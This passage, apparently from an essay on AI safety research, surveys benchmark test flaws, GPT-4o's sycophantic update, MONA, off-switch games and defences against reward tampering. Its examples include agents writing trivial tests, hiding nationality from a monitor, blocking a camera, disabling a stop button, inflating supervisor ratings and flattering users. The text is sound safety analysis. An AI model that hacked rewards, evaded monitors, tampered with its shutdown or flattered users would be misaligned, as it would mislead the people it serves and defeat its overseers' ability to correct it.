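Much recent evidence about evaluators comes from coding, where the grader is often an automated test or another language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that also tunes its language-model judge. The judge agreed with the correct verdicts much more often on the small tuning sample than it did in general. Some of the agents had also found the expected answers, which became clear when they passed a test case that was accidentally impossible to pass without them.

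OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model receives a description of a change to an existing program and hidden tests check the code it writes. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of all public tasks), and experienced engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details that the task never mentioned, and others passed incomplete programs.

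There is some independent evidence for the size of the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an audit of the whole set found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. That figure leaves out tests that are too lenient, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's.

Frontier models passed up to 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones, amounting to at least 7.7 per cent of all tasks. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. A model can also pass an overly strict test if it guesses the missing detail or has seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

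Lenient tests matter more as agents train or search harder. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests as the agents repeatedly tried to improve the code. The gap widened with the number of steps. Having the agents review their own work reduced the gap in a narrow range of conditions on one benchmark, but did not help consistently on the other.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of an older set of 500 problems, mainly found tests that were too strict. The auditors examined the 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of these, which is 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the full set. In one case the tests import a function by a name that the task description never gives, so a correct program that uses another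 name fails. Running the tests 1,000 times would give the same wrong verdict each time. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI first released the set.

These audits measure errors in tests that people use to compare models. They do not show what a model learns when it trains on such tests, and the share of faulty tests in training data could be higher or lower.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

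Biased feedback can change a model's behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused this, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

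A constructed example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the two answers tie at w = 0.4, and the flattering one scores higher at any larger w.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. In the standard method, a response's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. If a model flatters users half the time before training and the reward model scores flattery 0.1 higher, the trained model flatters 73 per cent of the time with β at 0.1 and more than 99 per cent of the time with β at 0.02. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise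 a similar result by Shapira and colleagues, that to a first approximation, training increases agreement with users if agreeable answers have a higher average reward among those the model already gives.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was weak evidence against sycophancy because it relied on user preferences, which had helped to cause the problem. The failure was partly visible before release, since some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released it anyway.

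The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback led to a correction in about five days, without anyone having predicted the fault. The correction may have come too late for users who had already acted on bad advice.

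### Limiting what the agent can gain from its evaluator

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the harm that results when evaluators can't recognise bad behaviour. It focuses on *multi-step reward hacks*, in which an agent gets a high reward through several steps that only work together, such as blocking a camera and then collecting a reward that depends on the camera.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happened afterwards.

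With MONA, a step towards the stop button gives the delivery robot no immediate reward, and it earns approval only if the supervisor thinks it helps with the delivery. Under ordinary training, the step would also get credit for the robot's later arrival at the goal. The supervisor can withhold approval because they see no use in the detour, even if they don't recognise it as tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues support this with a causal influence diagram. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it can gain from controlling the present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

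They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- *Writing tests and programs.* A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, so it earned a high reward with programs that failed better tests. MONA earned less reward but produced better programs.
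- *Loan decisions.* A model had to summarise an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. In these synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the monitor almost never objected. With MONA, changing the nationality left the decisions essentially unchanged.
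- *Boxes and a camera.* In a small grid, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the run ends when a camera sees this. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes. The MONA agent pushes in one.

The loan experiment is weaker evidence about monitors than it might seem. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid it. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it, so the monitor had little influence.

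MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and grading the result. The trained model again learned to encode nationality, this time in a way that steered the frozen model. Approval therefore has to come from a prediction, so the overseer's beliefs about the future partly replace the world model. When the overseer underestimates a good plan, the agent doesn't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players and would have been hard to learn with MONA.

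In a real system the overseer would often be a learned model too. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid with the boxes:

| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' released results. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because that agent usually failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work. It is still unknown whether an agent with learned approval would stay safe once it could do the task.

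MONA also does not prevent bad single steps. It would not have stopped GPT-4o's sycophancy, where one flattering answer is enough to earn the reward. If the robot could disable its button in one movement that looks like ordinary cleaning, a supervisor might approve it.

### An agent that interprets its corrections

In the loops described so far, a bad grade changes the agent regardless of what it predicts or believes. In another family of designs, the agent treats corrections as evidence about what people want and works out the best response. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest case. A robot is designed to maximise value for a person but is uncertain how much value its planned action has. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow the action or press the off switch.

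Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth 6 to the person with probability 0.7 and −8 with probability 0.3 (invented numbers). Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, because the person blocks the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options when the person is rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working, whereas an indifferent robot would only lack a reason to tamper with it.

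The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 4.2 − 6.6ε, so the robot waits if ε is below 36 per cent. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good waits only if ε is below 1.3 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct, and one that is not confident enough will be of little use. Their detailed calculations assume normally distributed beliefs and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error.

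Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when the robot's model of human values is wrong. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe action is worth 1. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

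A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because it expects either 2 or 54. The person loses 50 when the robot has the error and θ is 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The average loss is therefore 2.5, more than the most anyone can gain from the game. Letting the person command a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot understands the command but values shutting down at 0, so it carries on. More commands don't help either, because the robot can only learn about θ from them, and its mistake is in the formula.

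The person does better if the designer forces the robot to obey the command regardless of its beliefs. The person can then order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, shut it down. The payoff is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it has the error, so it averages 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, the faulty version will do so, and the average becomes negative again. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. Feedback that passes through a model of human values is subject to that model's errors, just as a plan is to the errors of L.

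### Whether more uncertainty is the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. A defender of their approach could reply that Carey's robot is too confident, and that a better one would allow for errors in its formula.

In Carey's example this can work. Suppose θ is 1 and the faulty robot knows this, but assigns a probability m to having the wrong sign. It believes that a person always presses when the action is harmful, and presses by mistake 1 per cent of the time when it is not. Each press then multiplies the odds that the sign is wrong by 100. The robot would lose 50 by carrying on if the sign is wrong and gain 54 if it is right, so it shuts down once the odds exceed 54/50, or 1.08. One press is enough if m is at least about 1.1 per cent, and two are enough if m is 0.1 per cent. If m is zero, the robot carries on however many times the person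 presses.

The defence requires the designer to include the actual error among the possibilities, even though nobody knows what it is. Carey objects that an agent cannot reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will have to leave some out. The robot also needs a good model of how people make mistakes. In the calculation above, mistaken presses are independent. Suppose the robot instead believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the person is confused and will keep pressing whatever happens. With m at 0.1 per cent, the odds of a wrong sign then never rise above about 0.1, and the robot ignores every press.

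A trial period may not reveal the problem. Carey considers an agent that follows people's instructions at first and acts independently only if its model predicted them well. If the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its predictions will look perfect. Once the agent acts independently, it may choose the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the agent has passed the trial without being able to distinguish obeying a shutdown command from ignoring it.

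A stronger argument for feedback in general is that people can also correct evaluators. Engineers found the faulty coding tests by reading them, held-out tests exposed the programs that passed only easy ones, and OpenAI withdrew its update once enough people had used it. In each case a second evaluator could examine the same behaviour as the first, which is impossible for events that happen only in an edited planning world.

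However, the second evaluator must not share the first one's bias or blind spot, and a second evaluation can take a lot of work. In OpenAI's first audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that advanced agents will eventually find strategies that no human overseer understands. A second human opinion may then be as wrong as the first.

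## Repairing the guarantee and combining it with feedback

A remaining dependence can make the delivery robot disable its stop button while every signal its operators watch stays normal. Feedback can catch this only after the robot has acted, and it passes on its evaluators' mistakes. Researchers have proposed several repairs, which differ mainly in how much they still require of L. The requirements range from small errors in every situation to nothing.

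### A guarantee with an error term

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds learning errors into the guarantee itself. The setting extends the off-switch game, with the same choice in each round between acting, switching off and waiting for a person's decision. The agent's score for the round is a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
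| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off without waiting | α₁ |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works | α₂ |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in other things worth preserving, such as the power supply (0 to −1) | α₄ |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, from −B to B | α₅ |

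The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps wide enough that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. The gaps give three margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for deference
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for truthfulness
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ for low impact, where c has to be the size of the smallest impact penalty that can occur

A violation means that the agent acts or switches off without waiting, lies, or has an avoidable impact. In a single round, its probability is at most

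(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (a + 4e)

Here e is the largest error in the learned score, and a is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one. In a constructed example with weights of 24, 12, 11, 10 and 0.1, and with B and c both 1, the margins are 15.8, 11.8 and 9.8. If e is 0.01 and the agent plans perfectly, the chance of a violation is at most 1 per cent. If the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.01 instead of 1, Δ₃ is negative and the proof no longer applies.

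Over T rounds with discount factor γ, the limit becomes

(a + 4e / (1 − γ)) × (sum of 1 / (Δⱼ − E) over the three margins) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

E is the most score the agent could lose across all later rounds by making a safe choice now. It equals 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is a cap on the score in one round. The theorem requires every margin to be larger than E.

The delivery robot can't meet this condition. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, E is 38M, and no margin can exceed 2M. Nayebi acknowledges in the appendix that choosing the weights well is enough only if γ is below 1/3, even with c at 1. The order of the weights lowers that limit to 1/9, because Δ₃ is at most α₄ while M is more than 4α₄. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping every round's rewards to the same range doesn't help when γ is 0.5 or above, because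 it reduces the benefit of a safe choice along with the possible later losses.

Even where the theorem applies, the limit grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With the weights above, γ at 0.05, perfect planning and an e of 0.001, the limit is 0.2 per cent for one round, 5 per cent for two and 95 per cent for three. Keeping it to 1 per cent over ten rounds would require an e of about 10⁻¹⁴. The last factor causes this growth. An agent that discounts later rounds loses little of its total score by misbehaving in them, so a nearly optimal total is weak evidence of good behaviour late in a run.

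The abstract describes e as a mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in *every* possible history, including those in which the robot has tampered with its button, where it has the least data. The robot would also have to wait for approval at each of its ten steps. And the proof assumes that waiting is harmless to the switch, so it doesn't cover an approved step that cuts the button's cable.

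Nayebi's second promise, that people are better off with the agent than without it, allows no error over several rounds. Its condition holds only if the expected task score is always at its maximum, B, and the permitted error is then zero.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether a violation will ever occur. For a fixed number of steps, people can instead estimate the chance of a violation by simulating the agent repeatedly and counting violations. But a simulation needs an environment written as code, which for a warehouse means L or something like it. The test in the proof is also lenient, because it accepts any agent whose estimated chance of a violation is below 25 per cent.

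### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs only one of its candidate world models to be accurate. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. This discourages trying anything new, so the agent can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

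Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of it asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem: with a suitable set of models and a high enough β, the agent will very probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, so the theorem could cover a cut cable that nobody thought of.

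The choice of β matters a great deal, for example when the robot plans this way in its edited world. Suppose three models fit the record equally well, with probabilities made up for this example. The correct model has probability 0.90. The second, which has a remaining dependence of 0.4, has probability 0.07. The third has probability 0.03 and agrees with the correct model except that disabling the button ends all reward.

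| β | Models considered | Driving straight, worst case | Disabling the button, worst case | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Correct model only | 5.99 | 5.40 | drives straight |
| 95% | Correct model and remaining dependence | 5.27 | 5.40 | disables it |
| 98% | All three | 5.27 | 0 | drives straight |

A moderately pessimistic robot is therefore worse here than one that acts on its most likely model. The robot counts being stopped as a bad outcome, so it guards against the edit having failed. It leaves the button alone only when it is pessimistic enough to give weight to a model in which tampering ends badly.

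More ordinary data won't change these probabilities. The three models differ only in their predictions about a robot that drives on after a press or disables its button, and the record contains neither case, so the outcome depends on the designer's initial probabilities. If all the models share the remaining dependence, as an ensemble trained on the same data may, pessimism can't recover the correct prediction.

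To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It asks if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case reward is zero. Disagreement between models lowers the worst case and so makes asking more likely. Dividing the values in the 98 per cent row by 10 makes immediate arrival worth 1. If the mentor would drive straight and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the robot then asks about 3 per cent of the time.

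Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to see that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. An agent can still learn from what a mentor avoids, without relying on the mentor to recognise danger in someone else's plan.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the candidate models. This is a mild assumption if the candidates include every computable model, but then nobody can do the calculation. A practical version would use far fewer models, so the assumption could easily be false. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep the safety properties, but they don't prove that they will.

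### Asking what people would have wanted

The next repairs protect the feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose reward function people update while the agents work. In its example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent visits. The agent can also reach a place where it can edit the function on its own, and an ordinary agent edits it to reward both rocks and diamonds.

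One proposed solution is a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then optimizes that function in the real world.

Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy is to stay at its charging point. Supervisors will choose either a lenient reward function, under which a run is worth 6, or a strict one, under which it is worth 4 (both numbers are invented). If they would choose each half the time without the robot's influence, the expected reward for a run is 5. An ordinary robot that can persuade them to choose the lenient function 90 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 5.8, so it has a reason to try. The counterfactual robot's expected reward is 5 whatever it says to them, because it can't influence what they would choose in the hypothetical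 case where it stays at its charging point.

The incentive argument still holds when L is wrong, as it did for the edited planning world. If L wrongly predicts that undisturbed supervisors would be lenient 90 per cent of the time, the robot expects 5.8 with or without persuasion. It therefore has no reason to manipulate them, but it will plan for the wrong mix of reward functions.

To predict that mix correctly, the robot has to learn how its behaviour affects people's updates, and that effect has to work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. If the robot also uses today's update to infer which update it would have received today at the charging point, it has to answer a question about a single case, and ordinary records may not be enough to answer it.

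The design can also discard a good correction. Suppose supervisors see the robot frightening people in an aisle and send it a stricter reward function. If the robot had stayed at the charging point, they would have had no reason to send one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore such an update.

Their other approach, *direct learning*, treats what people do and say as evidence about the reward function they intend. Nobody observes the intended function, so the agent can't learn from data how that function relates to people's messages. The designer has to specify the relation, and a mistake can lead the agent to dismiss valid corrections, as in Carey's example of the reversed sign. The usual assumption that people act roughly rationally also doesn't hold for messages the agent has tampered with.

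With either approach, the agent may still have an incentive to seek *more information* about the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate people to get it. As a fallback, they suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that people can replace a faulty process with one that uses the current reward function.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

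*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes *decoupled approval*, a training method that does not require predicting what people would have wanted. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the rated action.

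Suppose the robot can tamper with the supervisor's tablet so that it adds 3 to every rating. In this invented example, the supervisor rates driving straight 5.99 and tampering 5.40. Under ordinary training, the robot gets its rating after it acts, so tampering gets 8.40 while driving straight gets 5.99. Under decoupled approval, a robot that tampers half the time adds an average of 1.5 to both ratings. Driving straight then averages 7.49 and tampering 6.90, so driving straight keeps its lead of 0.59.

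Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as if nobody had tampered with the ratings, even if the supervisor doesn't detect the tampering. The proof requires the distortion to add the same amount to the rating of every action. If tampering instead adds 3 only to ratings *of tampering*, perhaps because the robot has persuaded the supervisor that it is harmless, training would make tampering more frequent once the robot does it more than about 19 per cent of the time.

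The result also applies to average ratings, and large distortions make individual ratings noisy. If the robot tampers half the time and adds 3, the difference between the actions' average ratings reaches two standard errors after about 53 ratings of each action. If the robot adds 300, this takes about 530,000 ratings of each.

In a 2020 test in a simulated three-dimensional environment built for studying tampering, ordinary agents tampered, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did their task well. The researchers artificially generated approval ratings that correctly reflected each action's long-term value. A human supervisor would have to predict that value, taking over part of the world model's role.

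Whether decoupling prevents tampering also depends on details of the training method. One of the two algorithms learns a value for each action and has to correct for requesting feedback on some actions more often than others. Without this correction, it can learn to tamper.

Decoupling could sometimes warn people before a bad act. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the detour to its button at each draw, there is a 47 per cent chance that a supervisor receives a question about the detour at least one step before the robot takes it. A planner that always picks its highest-ranked route lacks this randomness, so the designers would have to add it.

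### Testing the real button

A live test of the button does not rely on L. Operators press the button on randomly chosen runs, late enough that the robot has had time to tamper with it, and check that the robot stops. The test works equally well whether the robot disabled the button on purpose or cut the cable by accident.

A successful test doesn't show how large the margin is, since a robot with q at 0.3 passes every time. Establishing a low failure rate also takes many runs. The formula for the oracle's hidden answers puts the rate below 1 per cent after 299 successes, which take about 6,000 runs at one test per 20 runs.

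Testing can even cause the failure. If operators test 5 per cent of runs and a tested run ends without reward, the chance of a press rises from 30 to 33.5 per cent. Once L includes this, the threshold for the remaining dependence q, above which the robot disables its button, falls from 0.325 to 0.291. A robot with q at 0.3 that obeyed its button before the tests would now disable it. Operators can mostly avoid this by letting the robot finish its run after each test, provided that L learns to predict this.

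Tests with the button disconnected would address q directly, but the operators would need a fenced area or some other way to stop the robot.

### Adding feedback to the edited planning world

Now suppose the robot's q is 0.4. Driving straight is worth 5.27 in the planning world and disabling the button 5.40, so the robot disables it on every run. An evaluator notices 30 per cent of these detours, and operators test the button on 5 per cent of runs, independently of the evaluator. (Both figures are constructed.)

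| Safeguards | Chance of discovery per run | Average runs until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Edited planning world alone | 0 | never, unless somebody needs the button |
| With the evaluator | 30% | 3.3 |
| With button tests | 5% | 20 |
| With both | 33.5% | 3.0 |
| With both, but the evaluator can't see detours | 5% | 20 |

The tests are valuable mainly because the evaluator might have a blind spot. If the evaluator works as expected, they only reduce the average from 3.3 runs to 3.0. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a blind spot, the average with both safeguards is 6.4 runs. With the evaluator alone, there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody finds out until the button fails in use.

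That could happen soon, since people press the button on 30 per cent of runs. With both safeguards working, there is still a 56 per cent chance that somebody needs the button before or during the run in which the safeguards reveal the fault. With tests alone, the chance is 90 per cent. Testing the button after every update to L, before the robot returns to service, is therefore much better. A robot that disables its button on every run fails the first such test. Random tests remain useful for tampering that happens only in certain aisles or on certain shifts.

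Feedback can also prevent the failure by increasing the margin. Suppose the designers subtract 6 from the robot's reward whenever a supervisor notices that it has disabled the button, and L predicts that the supervisor will notice with probability n. Disabling the button is worth 5.40 − 6n. With q at 0.4, the robot drives straight if n is above about 2 per cent. Even if the edit fails completely, an n above 20 per cent is enough. If n is zero, the edit still protects the button as long as q is below 0.325.

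The robot therefore disables its button only if both protections are weak at once. However, n is L's prediction, which can be wrong. If supervisors actually notice 30 per cent of detours but L predicts 1 per cent, a robot with q at 0.4 still disables its button. The penalty starts to deter the robot only after it has been caught and L has learned from that.

### Layers that fail together

Holtman recommends several layers of protection to reduce the risk that all of them fail at once. He adds that policy discussions should be about reducing the risk to a level that is acceptable given the expected benefits.

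The layers may suffer a common-mode failure, in which a single error disables all of them. Suppose three layers each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each layer's failures come from the same error in L, which occurs 5 per cent of the time and disables all three, and the rest are independent, all three fail together slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, about 50 times as often.

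Adding a fourth safeguard that relies on L leaves that figure at about 5 per cent. If the fourth doesn't use L and fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 0.5 per cent. An operator should therefore count the separate sources of information behind the safeguards. Many of Holtman's safeguards rely on L, as does the second breach detector he proposes, which would search the planning world's list of objects for anything that shouldn't be near the agent's computer. He calls this useful redundancy, but concedes that misleading sensor readings could cause the list to show objects in the wrong locations.

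Despite this objection, two safeguards that share L can still back each other up against other failures on Holtman's list, such as random exploratory actions and incentives that L predicts correctly but the designer overlooked. To guard against an error in L itself, the operator needs a safeguard that gets its information from a source other than L.

Some of these are very simple. Holtman's time limit, for cases where people become unable to oversee the agent, needs only a clock. He also recommends a *heartbeat* for the cables that carry sensor data, a regular encrypted signal whose absence reveals a break. A heartbeat on the stop button's cable would expose a cut almost immediately, even if L contained no cable and no camera showed the cut. It wouldn't reveal whether the robot obeys the button, so the live tests would still be necessary.

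Layers can also weaken one another, as the button tests did when they lowered the threshold for q. Holtman considers making the people in the planning world stronger than real people, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight. He warns that this might make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous. The people who attack that agent in its planning world would then be stronger, which would presumably give it more reason to prepare against them. Similarly, a very high penalty for entering a safety zone gives the agent a reason to build defences around the zone, and these could injure bystanders.
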